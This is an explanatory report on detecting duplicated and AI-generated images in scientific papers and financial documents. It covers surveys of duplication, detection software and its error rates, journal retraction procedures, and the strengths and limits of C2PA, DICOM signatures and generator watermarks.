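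Breaking these rules doesn't prove intent to deceive. An author who uses the same control image twice may have picked the wrong file, or may never have run the second control. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates scientific images, says in Oh's *Data Integrity in Scientific Research* that many cases look like carelessness, although some show clear signs of photo editing. She adds that in some laboratories, up to a third of papers contain visible duplications.

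### A survey of 20,621 papers

The usual baseline for how common these problems are comes from Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*. Bik looked through 20,621 papers that mentioned western blots, published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. She worked by eye, using ordinary image software to adjust the colours when something looked odd. Her two co-authors then checked each suspected case, and a paper counted only if all three agreed. In total, 782 papers (3.8%) contained an inappropriate duplication:

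| Most serious problem in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | 230 | 29% |
| Duplication with a shift, rotation or reversal | 356 | 46% |
| Duplication with alteration, such as cloned bands | 196 | 25% |

The researchers could not determine anyone's intent, but they considered simple duplications the most likely to be honest mistakes. They thought the other two kinds were somewhat more likely to involve misconduct because they take deliberate effort.

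The true rate of problem images was probably higher than 3.8%, because the survey counted only duplications within a single paper and left out graphs, splices and tidied backgrounds. Bik may also have missed some duplications.

The share of papers with duplicated images ranged from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which already inspected figures before publication, to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. Screening may explain part of that difference, but papers in some journals may contain more images, and dishonest authors may avoid journals that screen. Duplications also tended to recur. The researchers checked 2,425 other papers by first and last authors whose work had contained duplications, and found more in 11.1% of them.

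### Rates since 2016

For a year from March 2023, the 15 journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) screened accepted papers with suitable images before publication, using Imagetwin, a commercial program that finds duplicated images. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff screened 2,627 papers and found duplications in 248. Other checks found undeclared splices in 125 papers and uneven adjustments in 37.

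Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the 248 by all 6,416 accepted papers, which gives 3.9%, and conclude that duplication has not become more common since the 2016 survey. But that survey selected papers likely to contain blots, so the rate among the 2,627 screened papers, 9.4%, is a closer comparison. The higher rate doesn't prove a rise either, because software can find copies that a person would miss, and ASM's cases included control images that authors had reused on purpose without saying so. The 2016 survey did not object to reusing a control within the same experiment.

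The rate is much higher in some fields. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) examined 608 animal studies of treatments for brain injury after a type of brain haemorrhage and found problems in 243 (40%), nearly all involving images. The team had set out to review the treatments and changed course when they noticed suspicious images, so this field is probably not typical.

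Aquarius and colleagues also searched more widely than Bik had, and found 133 papers with an image that overlapped one in a different paper. At most 141 papers, or 23%, had duplications within the same paper, the only kind that the 2016 survey counted. They list rates from other studies that range from about 4% in the 2016 survey to more than 25% in a sample of papers from the journal *Bioengineered*. The rate depends so much on the field and the search method that no single rate applies to all biomedical research.

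### How software finds a match

A typical matching program works roughly as follows. *Learning to identify image manipulations in scientific publications* (2021) describes step 1, and Acuna and Xiang (2020), in *Estimating a Null Model of Scientific Image Reuse*, explain steps 2 to 4 for ORB, a widely used method.

1. **Split the figure.** The program extracts the figures from the PDF and cuts them into panels or smaller regions, because a copied picture often fills only part of a figure.
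2. **Find landmarks.** It looks for distinctive points, such as the corner of a cell, in several versions of the panel at different sizes. An enlarged copy can then match the original at one of those sizes.
3. **Give each landmark a direction.** The program calculates which side of the surrounding patch is brighter. If I is the brightness at position (x, y), measured from the landmark, the direction is the angle θ = atan2(Σ y·I, Σ x·I). When somebody turns the picture by 90°, θ also turns by 90°.
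4. **Describe the surroundings.** The program lines up a fixed pattern of 256 pairs of points with θ. For each pair it records 1 if the first point is darker than the second and 0 if it isn't. Brightening the whole image changes few of these digits, because the darker point usually stays darker.
5. **Compare.** The program counts the digits that differ between two landmarks. Two random strings would differ in about 128 of the 256 places, while a landmark and its copy differ in only a few. A careful program also checks that many matching landmarks fit the same shift, rotation and change of size.
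6. **Search.** It compares the panels with one another, then with a database of published images.
7. **Ask a person.** A specialist examines each match and discards the false ones.

Detecting a mirrored copy requires an extra comparison with a flipped version, because rotation can't undo a flip. Some programs replace the hand-designed descriptions with a neural network. The 2021 paper used a Siamese network, which passes two images through identical copies of a network and compares the results.

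For the last step, ASM's specialist inspected the flagged images by eye, then laid one over the other in Photoshop and subtracted their colour values. Identical pixels subtract to zero, so a perfect copy turns completely black. The specialist reported a duplication to the ethics staff only if all three checks confirmed it.

### Imagetwin and Proofig in use

Bik used to search by eye and now uses both Imagetwin and a competitor, Proofig. She says in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (August 2026) that the tools are very helpful for scanning large numbers of papers but "are not perfect", so she and other investigators still look at papers themselves. She adds that both tools have trouble with AI-generated images. In her interview with Oh, she warned that very low-contrast images are especially likely to produce false or missed matches.

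Aquarius and colleagues also found that Imagetwin missed some duplications they had spotted by eye, and that its results could depend on whether a user uploaded a whole PDF or a single high-resolution image. Its database grew from 50 million to 75 million images during their project, and its algorithm improved, so they checked the same papers several times. They also had the company compare all 608 papers with one another, in case some were missing from the database.

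Proofig's database is larger, with more than 180 million published images according to *Proofig AI Joins the Silverchair Universe*, a company announcement from November (Hansen, 2026). Proofig is now available inside ScholarOne, which thousands of journals use to handle submissions. A journal can screen every new paper automatically or start the check at a later stage, and its staff can open a report on any flagged image.

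These tools have been much less useful for charts. During ASM's pilot, Imagetwin could not detect problems in graphs or line drawings, so it would not have detected a forged change from 50% to 54% in the bar chart of the two drugs.

### How much a match proves

Some matches between figures are much stronger evidence of reuse than others. Two microscope photographs with the same irregular arrangement of cells almost certainly show the same specimen, but two simple blot bands can look alike by chance. Acuna and Xiang tried to measure this difference. They collected 7.6 million figures from biomedical papers, described up to 500 landmarks in each, and estimated how common each kind of landmark was. Microscope photographs had the rarest landmarks, followed by blots and then printed text.

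An investigator could use such estimates to test an author's claim that two images match by coincidence. However, the estimates measure how rare an image's features are, not the probability that somebody reused the image.

Searching a huge database also makes chance matches more likely. Comparing 40 panels with 180 million images involves 7.2 billion pairs. Even if only one unrelated pair in a billion looked alike, the search would produce about seven false matches.

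A confirmed match shows that the same picture, or part of it, appears where two different ones should be, but not which label is wrong, who made the mistake or whether it was deliberate. In 2023, Marc Tessier-Lavigne stepped down as president of Stanford University after an investigation into alleged image manipulation in papers he had co-written. According to an editor's note in Oh's article, the investigation found that he had neither engaged in misconduct himself nor known of any manipulation. Jinjin Gu, who works on AI at the research institute INSAIT, told Times Higher Education that a detector can't establish intention and should not be the sole basis for an accusation.

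A clean result is even weaker evidence. If an author photographs two separate areas of one tissue sample and presents the images as coming from two different animals, there is no overlap for software to find.

### Training a model on artificial forgeries

General forgery detectors often do poorly on biomedical images. *BioTamperNet* (2026) attributes this to subtle textures, which differ from those in ordinary photographs. Developers also lack enough confirmed forgeries to train better models, so Nandi and Natarajan (2026), in *Rescind*, made their own. From 30,536 genuine images they produced about 534,000 forgeries in three ways:

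- **Copying:** a program outlined a feature, such as a cluster of cells, and copied it to another place or another image, sometimes after turning or resizing it.
- **Generating:** image generators replaced or removed the outlined feature.
- **Generating from a description:** a written description of the intended change guided the generator, and a medical vision-language model helped to discard results that didn't fit it.

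They used these images to develop Integscan, a model that marks suspicious pixels in an image. It looks for copies within and between images, and for the abrupt transitions that splices leave. When it finds a copy, it marks both the original area and the duplicate.

The real test images came from the collection behind Bik's survey. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score) for Integscan and the best older method:

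| Type of copy | Images, Integscan | Images, older method | Pixels, Integscan | Pixels, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between images | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Within an image | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The improvement therefore holds on real cases, though Integscan is better at detecting that an image contains a copy than at marking exactly where the copy is. A separate experiment in the same paper gives a score of 97% for marking copies between images. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.60 in the table, and the lower figure is safer to rely on.

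People had already found the real cases by eye, in papers from 2014 or earlier, so the test can't show whether Integscan would catch forgeries that people miss. Nandi and Natarajan acknowledge that their artificial forgeries may not represent more elaborate fraud, such as coordinated changes across several panels.

### From a flag to a retraction

If a journal finds a problem before publication, it usually first asks the authors confidentially for an explanation and may request the original data. Most of ASM's cases ended with a corrected figure or a clearer caption. Staff needed to consult the editors about only 12 of the 410 papers with image concerns. The journals asked for new experiments in three of those cases, accepted data from repeat experiments in three, and withdrew their acceptance in six. Staff spent an average of 1.5 hours resolving a concern before publication, compared with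 up to 10 hours afterwards.

A journal's response depends partly on how severe the problem is. In December 2021, STM, an association of academic publishers, released recommendations that sort image problems into three levels. According to Science Editor (2022), the level depends on the type and severity of the anomaly, whether it was intentional, and how much it affects the main conclusion. A table from the University of Iowa (2024) gives examples. At the lowest level, the authors explain and revise the figure, or the journal corrects a published paper. The middle level includes contrast so extreme that it deletes the background. At this level, the journal starts a formal investigation and notifies the authors' institution. The highest level is for clear signs of fabrication.

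For published papers, many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Its flowchart, COPE's *Inappropriate image manipulation in a published article* (2024), begins with a reader who reports a suspicion:

1. The editor thanks the reader, promises to investigate and may seek a second opinion.
2. If somebody has obviously edited part of an image in a way that affects the conclusions, the editor can consider retraction immediately.
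3. Otherwise, the editor describes the concern to all the authors without accusing them.
4. If they explain it satisfactorily, the editor apologises. If they made an honest mistake, the journal corrects the paper when its conclusions still stand and retracts it when they don't.
5. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the editor decides whether the evidence is clear enough to act on. Clear manipulation normally leads to retraction, though a correction may be enough if the change is very minor and most of the results remain valid.
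6. If the evidence is unclear, the editor asks the authors' institution for help. Meanwhile, the journal can publish an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about an unresolved problem.
7. The editor tells the reader the outcome.

Elsevier's guidance makes an exception to the usual order when there is evidence of substantial fabrication. The editor should then contact the institution before the authors or at the same time, so that the authors don't have a chance to destroy evidence.

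Institutional investigations can be slow. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE's revised rules tell editors not to delay a justified retraction while they wait for one. If a credible concern will take several months to resolve, the journal should publish an expression of concern. Andrew Grey, who has exposed many unreliable papers, welcomed the change but criticised the lack of a deadline, because a retraction notice can take many months to appear. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, says that retracted articles should stay public with a clear label and that the retraction notice should explain the reason.

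By the end of July 2025, at least 157 of the 243 problematic brain-haemorrhage studies had no notice from their journals, although Aquarius and colleagues had reported some of them only recently. A person or an AI model reading one of those 157 papers on the journal's website would have seen no warning. Journals had corrected 55 of the other studies, retracted 19, attached expressions of concern to seven and marked five as under investigation. Nine of the 55 corrected papers still had unresolved problems or turned out to have new ones.

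## Can people, detectors or AI models recognise an AI-generated image?

Duplication software such as Imagetwin searches for earlier copies of a picture, and a newly generated image has none. A generated image usually has no editing marks either, because the generator produces the whole picture at once. Bitesize Bio, a website for laboratory scientists, lists the marks that ordinary editing leaves, such as repeated blocks of pixels, traces of a cloning tool and uneven JPEG compression. A forger who asks a generator to alter a published figure runs a greater risk of detection, because the result may still resemble the original closely enough for the software to match them.

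### Expert reviewers and students

*Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026) tested whether experts could spot research images altered by AI. The researchers took 52 western blots and tumour photographs from 16 published papers and had ChatGPT Images 2.0 change each one so that it appeared to show a different result. A prompt might ask the model to keep the background and reverse the trend in a protein. Each forgery took five to ten attempts on average, and the researchers used only the successful ones, without retouching them.

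Twenty-four researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers, then judged the 104 images. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 38.5% of the forged images and the same share of the genuine ones. Some reviewers were far more suspicious than others, but this made them little better or worse at telling forged images from genuine ones.

The study left out failed attempts, so its results can't show how often ChatGPT produces a convincing forgery. But a real forger would also keep only the best attempt, so the selection makes the test more realistic in that respect. The study covered only two kinds of image.

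Students did better in an earlier study with an older generator. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) showed 816 German university students eight genuine images of mouse kidney tissue and eight made with Stable Diffusion. The 290 students who had never seen tissue under a microscope classified 54.5% of the images correctly, compared with 69.3% for the 526 who had. Ten of those 526 classified every image correctly, more than chance would explain if they were all equally skilled.

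An experienced pathologist might do better than the trained students, who were mostly undergraduates. But the students knew that some images were fake, and someone reviewing a paper usually has no such warning. Experience also does not always help, as the study of radiologists and AI-generated X-rays found.

Hartung and colleagues adapted the generator with only three or 15 genuine images, whereas a forger could easily collect hundreds. Students recognised the fakes from the three-image version more often than genuine images, but they did worse on the fakes from the 15-image version.

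### Traces in the pixels

Detectors look for differences that people can't see. Many generators compute a small version of an image and then enlarge it, which can leave a regular pattern. Suppose a generator doubles the width of a row of pixels by copying each one. A row with brightness values 10, 20 and 30 becomes

10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30

and the differences between neighbours alternate: 0, 10, 0, 10, 0. Real generators use more complicated rules and leave much fainter patterns. A detector can search for them by comparing neighbouring pixels or by frequency analysis, which breaks the image down into waves of different widths. A pattern that repeats every two pixels shows up as extra strength in the finest waves.

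Detectors can also examine noise, because a camera sensor adds slight random variation to a photograph, while a generated image may have none or a different kind. Other detectors use learned features. Developers train a neural network on many genuine and generated images, and it picks up differences that nobody specified in advance.

Ordinary processing can erase these traces. Resizing often averages neighbouring pixels. Replacing each neighbouring pair in the row above with its average gives 10, 15, 20, 25, 30. The differences are now all 5, so the alternating pattern has gone, but the row still runs smoothly from dark to light. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds many of the fine ones to zero. Elisabeth Bik told Times Higher Education that journals' heavy compression is one reason it is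 so hard to prove that a published image came from AI.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector typically gives each image a score, such as an 80% probability that AI made it, and the user chooses a threshold above which to flag images. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of forgeries caught against the share of genuine images wrongly flagged. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen forgery scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine image, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

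Luo and colleagues ran three commercial detectors on their 104 images:

| Detector | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 0.790 | 0.695–0.885 |
| Is It AI | 0.733 | 0.645–0.821 |
| Illuminarty | 0.485 | 0.372–0.598 |

The best detector scored the forgery higher than the genuine image in about 2,136 of the 2,704 possible pairs (52 forgeries × 52 genuine images), or 79%. It did clearly better than the reviewers, but no score threshold separated the two groups well. All three detectors were designed mainly for general images.

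A good AUC can also go with a badly placed threshold. For Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, the forgeries were 48 blots that ChatGPT generated from scratch in May 2024, and the genuine images were 48 blots from papers published in 2015. Three free detectors examined them, with a threshold of 50%. The table gives their sensitivity, the share of forged images they flagged, and their specificity, the share of genuine images they cleared. Gosselin first cropped each blot to four lanes, then to two:

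| Detector | Sensitivity, four lanes | Specificity, four lanes | Sensitivity, two lanes | Specificity, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 87.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% |

Cropping barely affected how well the detector Is It AI? ranked the images, with an AUC of 0.90 with or without it. But cropping lowered the scores of both genuine and forged blots, so the same threshold caught far fewer forgeries and raised far fewer false alarms. A journal that set its threshold using one kind of image could get very different results with another.

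The detector Is It AI? did worse in the later study, with an AUC of 0.73. This may be partly because generators have improved since 2024, but Luo and colleagues also used altered rather than wholly invented images and included tumour photographs. The detector itself may have changed too.

### When most flags are wrong

An editor who receives a flag wants to know how likely the image is to be forged. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common forgeries are. If p is the share of images that are forged, it equals

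(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose 2% of the blots submitted to a journal are forged, and the journal uses Is It AI? on four-lane images. The result is

(0.958 × 0.02) / (0.958 × 0.02 + 0.458 × 0.98) = 4.1%

If 20 of every 1,000 blots are forged, the detector would catch 19 of them but also flag 449 of the 980 genuine ones. About 24 out of every 25 flags would be on genuine images. A clearance is much more informative than a flag, since only about one in 600 cleared images would be forged, provided the forgeries resemble those in the test.

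The 2% is an assumption, because nobody knows how common generated blots are. Gosselin suggests using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious for other reasons. If 30% of the blots in those papers were generated, about 47% of the detector's flags would be correct. If only 2% were generated, a detector this sensitive would have to flag fewer than one genuine image in 50 for half of its flags to be correct.

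### Figures from an unfamiliar generator

Training a detector on scientific figures might solve this problem. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, collected 72,965 figures from open-access papers and 150,807 synthetic ones from two generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. They first tested nine detectors that had been trained on other kinds of image. These are the results for four of them:

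| Detector | Genuine figures cleared | Synthetic figures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LGrad | 98.9% | 8.5% |
| NPR | 94.9% | 13.2% |
| AIDE | 88.7% | 15.3% |
| Effort | 100.0% | 1.0% |

The detectors classified almost everything as genuine. Hu and colleagues give LGrad the best average accuracy, 53.7%, but they averaged the two figures in its row. For most of the other detectors, they averaged three, counting each generator separately. LGrad would score about 39% by that method, slightly below NPR and AIDE.

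Hu and colleagues resized the synthetic figures to match the genuine ones and simplified the colours in diagrams. This stopped detectors from relying on irrelevant differences, but it may also have made detection harder by removing some of the traces they use.

The researchers then trained all nine detectors on scientific figures. The table shows the average results:

| Trained on synthetic figures from | Genuine cleared | Nano Banana figures flagged | GPT figures flagged |
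|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana only | 86% | 83% | 49% |
| GPT only | 94% | 26% | 88% |
| Both | 94% | 74% | 88% |

Training a detector on a generator's images helped a great deal with that generator and much less with others. When the detector Effort was trained with Nano Banana as the only generator, it flagged 98% of Nano Banana figures but 28% of GPT figures. A detector could therefore miss most images from a generator released after the detector was trained.

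After training on figures from both generators, Effort was the best of the nine detectors. It correctly identified 94% of synthetic figures and 98.3% of genuine ones. If 2% of figures were synthetic, just over half of those it flagged would be synthetic, compared with 4% of the blots flagged by the free detector.

But that result is for clean images. After very light JPEG compression (quality 95 out of 100), Effort's average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 71.6%. NPR's fell only from 94.0% to 87.4%, though stronger compression reduced it to 75.9%. With heavy random noise, Effort scored 66.7%, the score a detector would get by calling every figure synthetic. If Effort did that, poor image quality would lead to accusations against honest authors as well as missed forgeries.

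### General AI models as examiners

A vision-language model can read the labels in a figure and assess whether its content makes sense, so it may detect problems that a specialised detector misses. *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 such models, nine specialised detectors and a group of people on 8,210 forgeries from 25 generators. Some forgeries were wholly synthetic, and others were genuine images with one altered area. Human checkers had already removed the 29% of generated images with obvious problems.

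In the first task below, the reader had to decide whether an image was genuine, partly generated or wholly generated, and could also answer "Not sure". The second asked whether the text in an image showed signs of AI, and the third whether someone had added, removed or changed the marked object:

| Reader | How much is generated? | Is the text AI-made? | What kind of edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 76% | 68% |
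| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 84% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 85% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51% | 76% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 59% | 45% |

The best models beat people at the first two tasks, but GPT-5.1 did worse on both than the older GPT-4.1. Newer models may do better, but these results give little reason to assume so. The models' average accuracy was below 50% on images from 11 of the 25 generators, and below 30% on images from four of those, including Nano Banana Pro. Small alterations were harder to recognise than wholly synthetic images.

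Specialised detectors had an easier version of the first task, because most only had to separate genuine images from forged ones. AIDE was the most accurate at 79.5%, but four-fifths of the images were forged. On a measure that gives genuine and forged images equal weight, it scored only 44.7%, about what it would get by labelling every image forged. In SciFigDetect, AIDE had made the opposite mistake and labelled most of the forgeries genuine. Its accuracy on one collection is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a journal's submissions.

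Blurring, compression and resizing hurt the specialised detectors much more than the vision-language models, which depend less on fine pixel detail. Zhang and colleagues suggest using both together. Haihong E, an AEGIS researcher, told Times Higher Education that a growing number of Chinese universities and publishers use her team's detection tools.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated pixels would not reliably detect fraud, because a misleading figure may involve no AI and an openly labelled AI illustration may be legitimate. Jinjin Gu pointed out in the same article that someone may take a genuine photograph and use AI to reduce noise, enlarge it or fill in part of the background. It is then unclear whether the whole image counts as AI-generated.

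### A ruler with twelve divisions

Sometimes an image's content reveals a forgery, and compression doesn't remove that evidence. In November 2026, readers questioned a cancer paper in the *Journal of Translational Medicine*, and one suspected that AI had generated its images. The paper showed a ruler beside its experimental samples. 熊 and 冯 (2026) confirmed that the ruler had 12 divisions per centimetre instead of the usual ten in *医学实验图片疑似AI生成？*, an article for the Beijing newspaper 新京报.

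Two days later, the university announced that its investigation had found fabricated or falsified data and figures in the paper. In the announcement, as reported in 新京报's *中南大学通报附属医院AI论文争议* (2026), the university doesn't say how the figures were made, so the use of AI remains a suspicion.

A ruler with impossible markings makes measurements in the image unreliable. If it has 12 divisions per centimetre instead of 10, a tumour 12 divisions long measures 12 mm when each division is read as a millimetre, but 10 mm by the centimetre numbers. The faulty ruler doesn't prove that the tumour is fake, since somebody may have altered only the ruler.

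Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) describes a clinical image in the New England Journal of Medicine that showed material from a patient's airways, with a tape measure along the top. A reader noticed that the numbers on the tape were out of order. The authors admitted using AI to move the tape measure but said that the medical content was unchanged, and the journal retracted the item 11 days after publishing it. One author remarked that AI could easily have corrected the numbers too, and a more careful forger would presumably use it to do so.

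Luo and colleagues advise reviewers to look for biological errors, such as a blot band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grows implausibly fast. They didn't test whether this advice would have helped their 24 reviewers.

### Receipts and bank statements

People also use AI to forge financial evidence. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has overtaken website templates as the most common way to fake an expense receipt. Emburse reports that about 40% of US employees in a survey had used AI to make a fake receipt (*Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI*, 2026), and that 29% of UK employees had used it to generate or alter one (*Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI*, 2026). Emburse sells expense-management software and benefits from concern about such fraud, so its figures need independent confirmation.

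Examining a receipt more closely may not help people tell whether it is AI-generated. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, people mistook genuine receipts and lists for synthetic ones 51.3% of the time. They cited creases, warped edges and crooked text, which are normal in photographs of thin printed paper.

Checking whether the details agree seems more useful. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents changed the names, addresses and account numbers in genuine bank statements, pay slips and tax forms. Three people experienced in reviewing loan documents each received 42 to 47 of the altered files, without being told about the changes. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) identified a real sign of editing, and all 14 involved numbers that didn't match. The reviewers also thought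 some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the originals looked the same.

The reviewers noticed a problem in 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but in only 5 of the 78 that contradicted another file and in none of the 31 with no contradictions. The study was small, and it can't measure false alarms because it included no unaltered files. A program could compare account numbers across 45 files more consistently than a tired reviewer, but it would find nothing wrong if the forger had made the numbers match.

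## What can show that a figure comes from the data it claims to show?

If a forger has made every visible detail of a picture consistent, a reviewer will find little wrong by looking at it, but can ask for outside evidence. A provenance record, which is signed information attached to a file, can show which device or program made the picture and how people edited it. These records are more useful for photographs and scans. For charts, the underlying data is more useful, because the reviewer can check whether it produces the chart.

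### How C2PA signs an image

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a photograph. A camera that supports the standard does the following:

1. **It computes a hash.** A hash is a short string of digits calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one of the pixels it covers produces a different string.
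2. **It lists statements about the image.** These include details of the camera, along with the hash.
3. **It signs the list.** The camera does this with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the list, but can't sign a new one.
4. **It attaches a certificate.** The certificate links the key to a signer, such as the camera's maker. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue certificates.

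To check the photograph, a program called a validator recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature and certificate.

If somebody crops the photograph in software that supports the standard, the software keeps the first record and adds a second, which lists the crop and contains a new hash. Other software may delete the record or keep the old hash, which no longer matches the cropped image. A screenshot is a new file with no record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that most ways of uploading an image also strip the record.

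C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have working applications of the standard, but few images on the web seem to carry a record. *C2PA content credentials*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports a July 2026 web crawl in which 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one. Thirteen of the records were valid, one no longer matched its image, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any.

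A missing record is therefore very weak evidence of forgery. Suppose 2% of a journal's images are forged, no forgery has a record, and 0.22% of the genuine images do. Learning that an image has no record raises the probability of forgery from 2% to 2.004%. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* suggests that a missing record should prompt further scrutiny. That could become reasonable once most laboratory instruments sign their files, but it would be unfair to a researcher who made a blot in 2015, six years before C2PA existed.

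### Where a valid signature can mislead

A signature can also fail to reveal tampering. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA specifications and several validators, and found that an attacker could replace a file's trusted timestamp without detection. They also changed the recorded location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator still displayed the false location because the hash didn't cover that part of the file. They advise against relying on the standard yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures.

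Validators also gave conflicting results. After a photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still accepted the signature and another rejected it, and neither reported the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.

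Fixing all this would still not establish what was in front of the camera. A valid signature shows which key signed the statements and that they haven't changed since, but not that they are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. A researcher could deliberately put the wrong samples in a blot, photograph it with a signing camera and label the lanes with the samples that were supposed to be there, and the photograph would still be genuine.

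A forger could also photograph a fake on a screen, which is hard to rule out even with Apple's new signing system. Apple (2026) describes a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the camera sensor signs the pixels before the phone's software can alter them. The phone also obtains secure timestamps before and after the photograph, so it must have been taken between them. The system makes it much harder to insert false pixels, but light from a screen is still real light when it reaches the sensor. Developers quickly raised this objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the company's fraud checks look for such pictures.

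Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that a camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. This check would probably help little with western blots, because a blot is also flat.

### Signed scans

Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, which has its own digital signatures. Under DICOM (2024), the device that creates a scan can hash the pixels together with fields such as the creation date and equipment details, then encrypt the hash with its private key. Any system that receives the scan can recompute the hash and detect a later change to the pixels. DICOM (2026) also provides for a second signature when a technician or doctor approves the scan, to show that the pixels are still the ones that person saw.

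These signatures don't necessarily cover the patient's name or identification number, which the device may sign but doesn't have to. If it doesn't sign them, somebody could put another patient's name on a genuine scan and the signature would still be valid.

Routine handling can also break a signature. An archive that forwards a scan may reformat some of the fields. Under DICOM's rules for secure use, the archive is supposed to remove any signature this might invalidate and sign the parts it verified on arrival. The final recipient may then see only the archive's signature and has to trust that the archive checked the scanner's. Removing a patient's identity causes a similar problem. According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, most ultrasound devices draw the patient's name into the picture, so a hospital that erases the name before sending the picture to an outside AI model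 changes the signed pixels.

There appears to be no published count of how many scans carried a digital signature in 2026. Signing is optional, and the template manufacturers use to describe their products (DICOM, 2026) lets them write "N/A" under digital signatures. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed slow adoption to the lack of a widely used system for checking certificates. In an undated interview with Diagnostic Imaging, an expert said manufacturers had not implemented most of DICOM's security features. A draft supplement from March 2026 would add new kinds of signature to the standard.

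Archives more often use plain hashes. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes how OpenNeuro, a repository for brain scans, hashes each file on arrival and rechecks the hash periodically. This detects damage or tampering that happens after the upload, but not before it. An intruder who could change both the scan and the stored hash might also escape detection.

Signatures and hashes matter more now that forged scans are hard to spot. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* warns that a person could use AI to make their own normal chest X-ray show disease, for example to support an insurance claim. It recommends signatures, hash checks and logs of each transfer.

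### Watermarks from image generators

A camera can sign a picture to help show that it is genuine, and an image generator can add a watermark to help show that it is synthetic. Google's SynthID watermark slightly changes the pixels in a way that a detector can see but people can't. The Office of Research Integrity describes it as robust to most cropping, resizing, heavy JPEG compression and screenshots, which remove a C2PA record. OpenAI, NVIDIA and ElevenLabs have also adopted SynthID.

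*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses C2PA records and SynthID together, so that one can survive if the other is lost. It advises anyone who relies on these marks to test whether they survive ordinary processing. A journal's submission system, for example, might damage them.

If an author presents a picture as a microscope photograph but it contains an AI generator's watermark, the author needs to explain why. The reason may be innocent, such as the use of AI to reduce noise. The absence of a watermark shows very little, because a forger can use a generator that doesn't add one.

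To check for these marks, an AI reviewer would have to run separate programs on the original file. Most watermarks need a detector from the company that made the generator, and the leading models don't receive the part of a file that contains a C2PA record.

### Uncropped blots and instrument files

According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), journals were already planning to request original images alongside the edited versions when Photoshop was still the main concern. Cytiva's *Ensuring image integrity in scientific research* (2024) questions whether reviewers should accept a cropped western blot as proof. Cytiva sells laboratory imaging equipment, so it has an interest in the answer.

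A published blot often shows only a narrow strip of the membrane. The uncropped version also shows the other lanes, the membrane's edges and usually the markers that indicate the proteins' size. A reviewer can use these to check that the band is in the right place, that the lanes were really next to each other and that nothing important lies outside the strip.

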